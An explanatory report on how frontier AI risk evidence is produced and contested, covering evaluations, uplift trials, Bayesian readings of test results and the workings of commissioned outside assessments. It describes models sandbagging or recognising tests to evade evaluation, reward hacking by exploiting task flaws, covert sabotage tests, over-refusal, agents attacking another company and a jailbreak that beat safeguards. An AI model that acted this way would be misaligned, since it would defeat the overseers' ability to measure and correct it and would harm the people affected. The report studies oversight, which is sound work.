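# How disputes over frontier AI risk evidence are settled, and what developer-commissioned evaluations contribute

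## What counts as evidence of frontier AI risk, and who produces it?

Evidence of frontier AI risk consists of the test results, incident records and expert judgements people use to assess how dangerous the most capable AI systems are. The dangers include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, theft of the systems, and systems that act against their developers' intentions. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside organisations also contribute, often using access that only those companies can grant.

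A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release and use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The paper proposes outside inspection of AI companies, and several of its 48 authors work for organisations that might do the inspecting. Regulators more often use computing power or money spent, which are easier to measure but are only proxies for capability.

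An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses. The developer reports the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe tests and safeguards. A risk report goes further by making a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic wrote one in 2025 on the danger of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models.

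A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. The policy sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or take other action. OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework.

### From a test result to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes safety frameworks as a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

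Suppose a company worries that a model it is preparing to release could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff ask the model to troubleshoot the laboratory steps that specialists consider hardest, and the model scores above the threshold. The company can still release the model, but it must first add protection, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and monitoring conversations for them. Testers then try to get around the protection. If they mostly fail, managers may judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. If they succeed, managers may postpone the release or restrict who can use the model.

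A critic could object at several points in this chain. The Forum itself warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and be a poor indicator of the ability to build a weapon. The testers may have been less persistent than a real attacker. No measurement can determine how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### The kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 under its former name, describes the main methods. The one that needs the fewest resources is an automated set of questions, with another model marking the answers against a rubric written by specialists. To measure hacking skills, testers give the model software tools and ask it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also probe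 the model freely, which gives more depth on fewer topics. The institute advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

A low score on any of these is hard to interpret because scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Better prompts, extra training or more tools can raise the same model's score. A test can show that a dangerous ability exists, but finding none may only mean that the test was too weak.

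Tests of behaviour examine what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it deceives its users or cheats on a task. Their particular weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In a statement reported by NPR in September 2026, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results seldom reveal much beyond the setting of the test. He nevertheless saw strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

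Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, monitoring and other protections hold up against people trying to defeat them. A tester who confuses them with capability tests can mistake a well-guarded model for an incapable one. For this reason, OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5's biological and hacking abilities versions of the model with and without the usual protections, as it describes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

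Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task. One group works with the model and another with existing tools such as internet search. These trials address the risk more directly than a model's own score does, but the AI Security Institute notes that they are slow, need careful design, and must use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Developers also use a quicker method. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology specialists try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. No novices took part, so the scores are informed opinions about uplift.

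Incident records describe what systems have done in actual use or, sometimes, in tests that went wrong. They avoid the objection that tests are artificial, but they are uneven. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, mixes events involving frontier models with self-driving car accidents and a textbook's invented citations. An incident enters the record only if someone notices and reports it, and Brundage and colleagues point out that bad publicity gives developers a reason to keep quiet. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on how readily people report them as well as on how dangerous the systems are.

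Staff surveys ask employees how much a model speeds up their work, for example, or whether they feel free to raise concerns. In a survey of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These answers are impressions, but they can expose problems that no test of the product would find. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of the safety culture at a frontier AI company.

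Forecasts extend the other evidence to models that do not exist yet. When METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, analysed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also projected how capable the company's models would become. It based the projection partly on what OpenAI had told it privately about its plans. Outsiders could check METR's reasoning but not this private information.

### Who produces the evidence

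A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Its evaluation is commissioned if the developer invited it, whether the developer pays for the work or only grants the necessary access. Payment alone is therefore a poor guide to a developer's influence. It also matters who chooses the evaluator, who grants access, and who controls publication.

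Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, begun in early December 2026, in which OpenAI and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, control different parts of the process. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information before publication.

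The same questions separate five producers of evidence.

| Producer | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract; the developer often reviews the text |
| Non-profit that takes access but no fee | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors; the developer may cover computing | Developer | Usually the evaluator, after the developer's review |
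| Government institute | Government, by agreement with the developer for unreleased models | Taxpayers | Developer, for unreleased models | Varies; public reports are uncommon |
| Uninvited outsider | The outsider | The outsider or its funders | Nobody; the product is public | The outsider |

In-house teams know the model best and can test it for longest, but they work for a company that wants to release it. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

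Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would directly fund evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR accepts no fees from AI companies but uses their models for free, and it has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

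These labels describe individual engagements better than organisations. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, but some decline it, so the same non-profit may be paid for one project and not for the next.

Government institutes bring public money and, in matters of national security, knowledge that private evaluators lack. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees. The UK institute still needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, so its pre-release tests are in that sense commissioned, though its tests of products already on sale need not be. In its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the US and UK institutes together with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as an additional layer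 of validation.

Uninvited outsiders, such as academics and customers, can publish without anyone's permission. But they cannot test as deeply, because they lack access to unreleased models, internal records and, in most cases, versions without safeguards. Some of their tests also breach a developer's terms of use, which is why Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research.

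### How outside testing grew

Outside testing before release developed in 2023, when OpenAI gave independent groups early versions of GPT-4 and, in November, the UK institute began building its team. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, several leading companies pledged to support outside evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contrasts that pledge with the evaluators' fragile finances. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes in November 2024, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). In 2025 outsiders began to examine developers' arguments as well as their models, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage. By then some people were asking for audits, in which outsiders check a developer's claims or conduct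 against a stated standard, though few standards existed. Pressure rose in 2026 after OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised embedded assessments, in which outside reviewers work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced partnerships with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access far narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like".

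### What people dispute, and how disputes end

People who disagree about this evidence may be arguing about what happened, what it means, or what should be done. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI involves all three. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Computer logs and witnesses can help establish whether each incident happened as he describes. Bonta also says the incidents show a "loss of control" and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. Someone could accept that all 80 happened but reject that reading, for example by arguing that they were unrelated mistakes. Two people who share his reading could still disagree about the remedy because one worries more about another incident and the other worries more about delay.

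Some disputes end because one party persuades the other. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. The experts recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it declined others.

OpenAI did not need the reviewers to agree when it declined some of their recommendations, because the decision to release was its own. The dispute ended because OpenAI had the authority to decide, just as a regulator or court can end a dispute by ruling on it. Such a decision determines what will be done, but the losing side may still believe that it read the evidence correctly.

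Later events can also settle these disputes, more readily when a warning comes true than when it does not, because a year without a disaster could mean either that the risk was small or that people were lucky. Boeing managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns during the certification of the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and a 2020 US law then limited how far manufacturers may certify their own safety-critical systems.

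## Why do experts read the same test results differently?

Getting from a test score to a claim about risk takes several inferences, and someone who accepts the score may reject one of them. Experts can therefore disagree even when they have the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what overall conclusion to draw from it.

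Suppose a developer asks a model to troubleshoot difficult laboratory steps, and the model scores below the threshold. To conclude that the model could not help someone make a weapon, a reader has to believe that the testers drew out its best performance, that the questions measure troubleshooting rather than general knowledge, that written answers predict what happens in a laboratory, and that the model was not hiding its ability. Some doubt will remain even then, and people disagree about whether the developer must dispel it or the critic must show that it is justified.

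Weak elicitation undermines reassuring results but not alarming ones, while doubt about whether written tests predict laboratory work mostly undermines alarming results. An expert may therefore be consistent in distrusting both low and high scores.

### How hard the testers tried

Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills. When it later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 essay that recounts the episode, argues that allowing several attempts better reflects real use. A model that solves a task on 15% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸). Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run eight versions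 of a program and keep one that works, but someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gains much less from extra attempts.

The essay also objects that outsiders cannot see most of a company's elicitation, and concludes that reported scores understate what models can do, sometimes massively. It does not conclude from this that the models are dangerous. It says that one of Meta's models lacked dangerous hacking skills, but argues that Meta's tests had not established this. Developers concede part of the point. Anthropic (2025) warned in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's ability to commit sabotage.

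Readers can also disagree about whether a low score reflects a limitation or concealment. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier models under two conditions of SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. Anthropic was confident that the drop was real. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it suspicious and objected in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2* that Anthropic had not explained its confidence. He would distrust any future model's failure on tests of this kind, because a model with something to hide has a reason to fail them. He still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6.

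### What the test measures

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. They reviewed more than 400 published benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. Other benchmarks mix several abilities. For example, if a test requires answers in a particular data format, a model that handles the format badly may appear to lack knowledge it has.

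A safety benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it covers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two checks from psychology: tests of the same quality should agree, and tests of different qualities should not simply duplicate each other. One benchmark in its catalogue has a part on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and another part of multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's creators describe the whole as a measure of "LLM safety", although a model could do well on one part and badly on the other.

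On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on what makes a safety evaluation sound. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The paper's main example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly while failing people who need support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to define what they are measuring before they start, and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

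The paper also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless by itself. In Anthropic's method, a second model plays the user and adapts to the answers, and the tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. Under this rule, a model that mishandled 3% of its responses, independently of one another, would fail about 14% of five-response conversations.

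Scoring introduces further errors. Anthropic warns that AI graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from the same company. It recommends that developers check these graders against human experts, use new test questions because a model may have seen old ones in training, and report statistical uncertainty. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a separate guide for researchers, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. For a pass rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way with 100 items and three with 1,000, so a five-point improvement on the smaller test could be chance.

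These recommendations would make a developer's results easier to check, but no one has to follow them. They also give critics grounds to question past claims, including Anthropic's, that one model was safer than another.

### From the test to real conditions

A valid test of a model can still be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs on fixed inputs and so leave out much of the setting where it will operate. The gap between test results and practical use persists in the newest systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee,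 not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Test scores and practical results conflict most clearly in biology. Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and they help beginners do better on some of these tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only ordinary internet access, on tests taken at a computer. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% and made the odds of a correct answer about four times as high (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models often came close to expert scores or exceeded them, although on one test of long written answers they did no better than novices without models.

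In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instructions or human help on five tasks representing stages in the production of a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

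Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

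Other results from the same trial look less reassuring. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The trial shows no sign that models turned novices into competent virologists, but someone who worries about a persistent novice with more than eight weeks may care more about the intermediate steps.

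The computer-based study and the laboratory trial are compatible, because answering a question is only part of laboratory work. Chat records showed that the models could give participants useful step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often got important specifics wrong in others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them increasingly believed models would have helped. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should concentrate on measuring uplift in people. The trial supports their case against relying on benchmarks, but it tested models from mid-2025, so its results cannot establish what novices could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

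### Perceived and measured speed in software

In software, the conflict is between people's impressions of their work and a measurement of it. This matters for risk because AI developers use staff estimates to judge how much AI is speeding up the creation of more capable AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial on the subject. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

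The programmers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also wrongly predicted a reduction, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, several of them specific to the setting. They cautioned against concluding from the slowdown that AI is useless elsewhere, or using it to predict how later models would perform.

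The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now historical. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among ten programmers who had taken part in the first, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The second trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

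Other methods give higher figures but have their own problems. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise skip, which raises speed more than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, or because they gave it too much weight. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

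METR also tried using an AI model to estimate how long its staff's work would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 records of coding sessions. The estimated time savings for seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher treated these estimates as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

A pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models so that nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without an unaided group, the pilot cannot show how much either model adds to unaided work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities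 are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore no reason to think that AI slows programmers down today. But the programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is still a reason to be careful with surveys. METR considers its own questions about value more informative than Anthropic's questions to its staff about speed.

### What a clean result proves

Testing whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, is harder than testing what it can do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, shows how much a clean result should reassure someone. The calculation needs three numbers: the probability of misalignment before the test (the prior), the share of misaligned models that the test catches, and the share of aligned models that it wrongly flags.

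Suppose that 5% of models are misaligned and that the test wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned and 950 are sound. A test that catches 80% of misaligned models will miss ten of them, and it will pass 855 of the sound ones. Of the 865 models with a clean result, ten are misaligned, or about 1.2%. If the test catches only 30%, it misses 35, and 3.9% of the models that pass are misaligned. In general, with a prior *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

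probability of misalignment after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| Prior | Clean result, test catches 80% | Clean result, test catches 30% | Alarm, test catches 80% | Alarm, test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 30% | 14% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 25% | 77% | 56% |

Two experts can agree that a test is weak and still reach very different risk estimates (3.9% and 25%) because their priors were far apart. Experts who share a prior can also disagree about how much the test would catch. With a 5% prior, even the better test's alarms are false about 70% of the time, so a developer that dismisses a single alarm may be acting in good faith.

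In July 2026 Alexa Pan analysed how reliable pre-release alignment assessments are. Their reliability depends on how often they detect misaligned models (the detection rate) and how often they wrongly flag sound ones (the false-alarm rate). The detection rate is especially hard to establish because researchers need models they already know to be misaligned. They can train some deliberately. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Catching these models does not show how often the audits would catch a model that was trying to stay hidden.

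Evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate for the models that the test is meant to find. If a test catches 80% of misaligned models that do not recognise it and none that do, and misaligned models recognise it five times in eight, the detection rate falls to 30%. Running more tests may not help. Five independent tests that each catch 30% would reduce a 5% prior probability of misalignment to about 1.5% if all came back clean. If models recognise all five tests from the same clue, so that the tests miss the same models, the probability stays close to 3.9%.

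METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 was about the sensitivity, or detection rate, of the alignment assessment. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) feared that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Someone with a low prior can consistently hold both views, because the probability stays low even if the test is weak.

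Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. However, Anthropic judged in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. A sceptic could object that this judgement relies partly on tests of deception, which a model that is deceptive enough could also defeat.

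Researchers have had some success in making tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute built a test environment that models could not reliably distinguish from ordinary use. When researchers asked, however, models could still tell alignment tests from harmless everyday work by the tasks themselves. This does not show that models notice the difference unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable by humans, giving outside evaluators meaningful access, and strengthening safeguards after release, which is useful even if the tests were wrong.

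### Who has to prove what

Experts who agree on the probability of a disaster may still disagree about whether to delay a release, because they weigh the losses differently. If delay would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the loss from delay. Assuming a misaligned model would certainly cause the disaster, a 1.2% chance of misalignment justifies delay only if the disaster's loss is at least 87 times the loss from delay. At 25%, it must be at least four times as large. Someone who puts the ratio at a thousand would delay after any of the four clean results in the table, while someone who puts it at three would release after any of them. Better testing would not change either decision if the probability stayed between 1.2% and 25%.

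The case for acting when danger cannot be ruled out begins with the fact that a developer can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer also controls most of the evidence. It has a reason to test thoroughly if it must show that a model is safe, but it benefits from weak tests if it can release the model until someone finds danger. Anthropic took a precautionary approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025).

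The best reply is that no test can rule out danger completely, so the rule, taken literally, would prohibit every release. It would burden people with legitimate uses, such as biologists whose questions a heavily guarded model refuses to answer. Supporters can respond by specifying in advance how low the probability of danger must be. That is more workable, but it requires estimating how often tests detect danger, and a developer could choose an optimistic estimate.

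Some experts want positive proof of danger before a model is restricted, meaning evidence that it adds to what people can already do. They can point to the biology trial, in which models gave novices at most a modest benefit in the laboratory, although scores on written tests had suggested a large one. Meta made a similar comparison in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It concluded that its programming model posed no frontier risk beyond that of existing AI, and released it for anyone to download.

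The best reply to that position is that proof of this kind may arrive too late. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, when more capable models were already available. Comparing each release with its competitors also allows risk to accumulate, since every developer can truthfully report that it added little. In the third version of its safety framework, Anthropic commits to reporting the total risk as well as the risk its own models add. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the framework's standard is a "strong argument" and that the framework can be revised, so outsiders must largely trust the company to judge whether its own argument is strong enough.

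The significance of an unsuccessful safety argument depends on who has the burden of proof. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. That finding counts against release if the developer has to prove safety, but if critics have to prove danger, they would still need evidence of it.

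## How does a commissioned evaluation work, from contract to published report?

In a commissioned evaluation, the developer chooses an evaluator, they agree on confidentiality and scope, and the developer grants access for a set period. After testing the model, the evaluator sends the developer a private report, considers the developer's comments and redaction requests, and then publishes. The developer has some control at each stage, even if the evaluator alone decides what to conclude. Brundage and colleagues write that the contracts are custom, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

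### Choosing the evaluator and agreeing on terms

The developer first decides whether to have an outside evaluation. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Neither phrase commits the developer to an outside test of any particular model.

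Evaluators specialise, so the choice of evaluator affects which risks get examined. A developer that invites only biologists will get no outside evidence about hacking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives three reasons for using outside evaluators: to confirm a developer's claims, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator who repeats the developer's own test may catch a mistake in how the staff ran it but will probably share the developer's blind spots, whereas a new test may find something the developer never looked for.

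Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. More than 100 people signed the letter.

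The contract also sets out what the evaluator may disclose. Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since a leak could help a competitor or show an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. But a broad non-disclosure agreement can prevent an evaluator from publishing a problem it found outside the agreed subject. Such questions are easier to settle in advance than after the evaluator has found something embarrassing.

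### Deciding what the test should establish

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a test might support: that a model can do something, that its safeguards can withstand an attack, or that it performs better than another model. Each claim needs a suitable harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably assemble. A safeguard test should match the resources of the attacker it simulates. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models, even if this understates what one of them can do.

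The budget can change the result considerably. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. It also wants evaluators to consider the cost of each success. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average. A criminal might gladly pay that, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

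Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Developers influence these choices through the advice and materials they supply. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, because customers are likely to use the model that way. This helps evaluators avoid an artificially low score. It does not prevent further tests, but an evaluator with little time may do only what the developer suggests.

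The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows how the developer's materials can affect a finding. The institute's experts found a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had provided, which was enough to demonstrate a weakness. If the attack had failed, the result would have been reassuring only about the kinds of request OpenAI had included.

### What each kind of access can reveal

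*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed description of evaluators' access. Its taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can give evaluators a lot of one and little of another.

An evaluator with black-box access can question the model and read its output but cannot see its internal workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of those workings and the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output). The table also includes access to documents and staff, from which an evaluator can learn things that no test of the model would reveal.

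| Access | Questions it can help answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How does the product behave for customers, and do its safeguards hold? | Safeguards may hide the model's abilities, and the developer has already released it |
| Unreleased model | Are there dangers the developer could address before release? | The released version may differ |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past its protections? | It does not show how hard the protections are to defeat |
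| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back, and did it recognise the test? | The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer |
| Further training and output probabilities | What might extra training bring out, and how likely is a rare answer? | They can expose secrets of the model's design |
| Full access to internals | Does the model have abilities or hidden triggers that questioning misses? | It carries the greatest risk of theft |
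| Internal documents | Do the developer's own results support its public claims? | The evaluator may not know what is missing |
| Staff | Do people follow the written procedures, and what do the documents omit? | People may be mistaken or reluctant to speak |

Evaluators of biological risk often need more than one version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI intended to launch and one without its usual restrictions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities and safeguards, relied on a statement that one of the versions it received was the representative launch candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refused more than 90% of high-risk requests.

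When a model's answers look good, its visible reasoning can still give evaluators a reason for caution. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was holding back. However, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples from a comparison condition.

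Grey-box access is particularly useful for measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99¹⁰⁰), and would need to ask about 300 times to reduce the chance to 5%. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text, so an evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly. They are less helpful when the same dangerous advice could be worded in thousands of ways.

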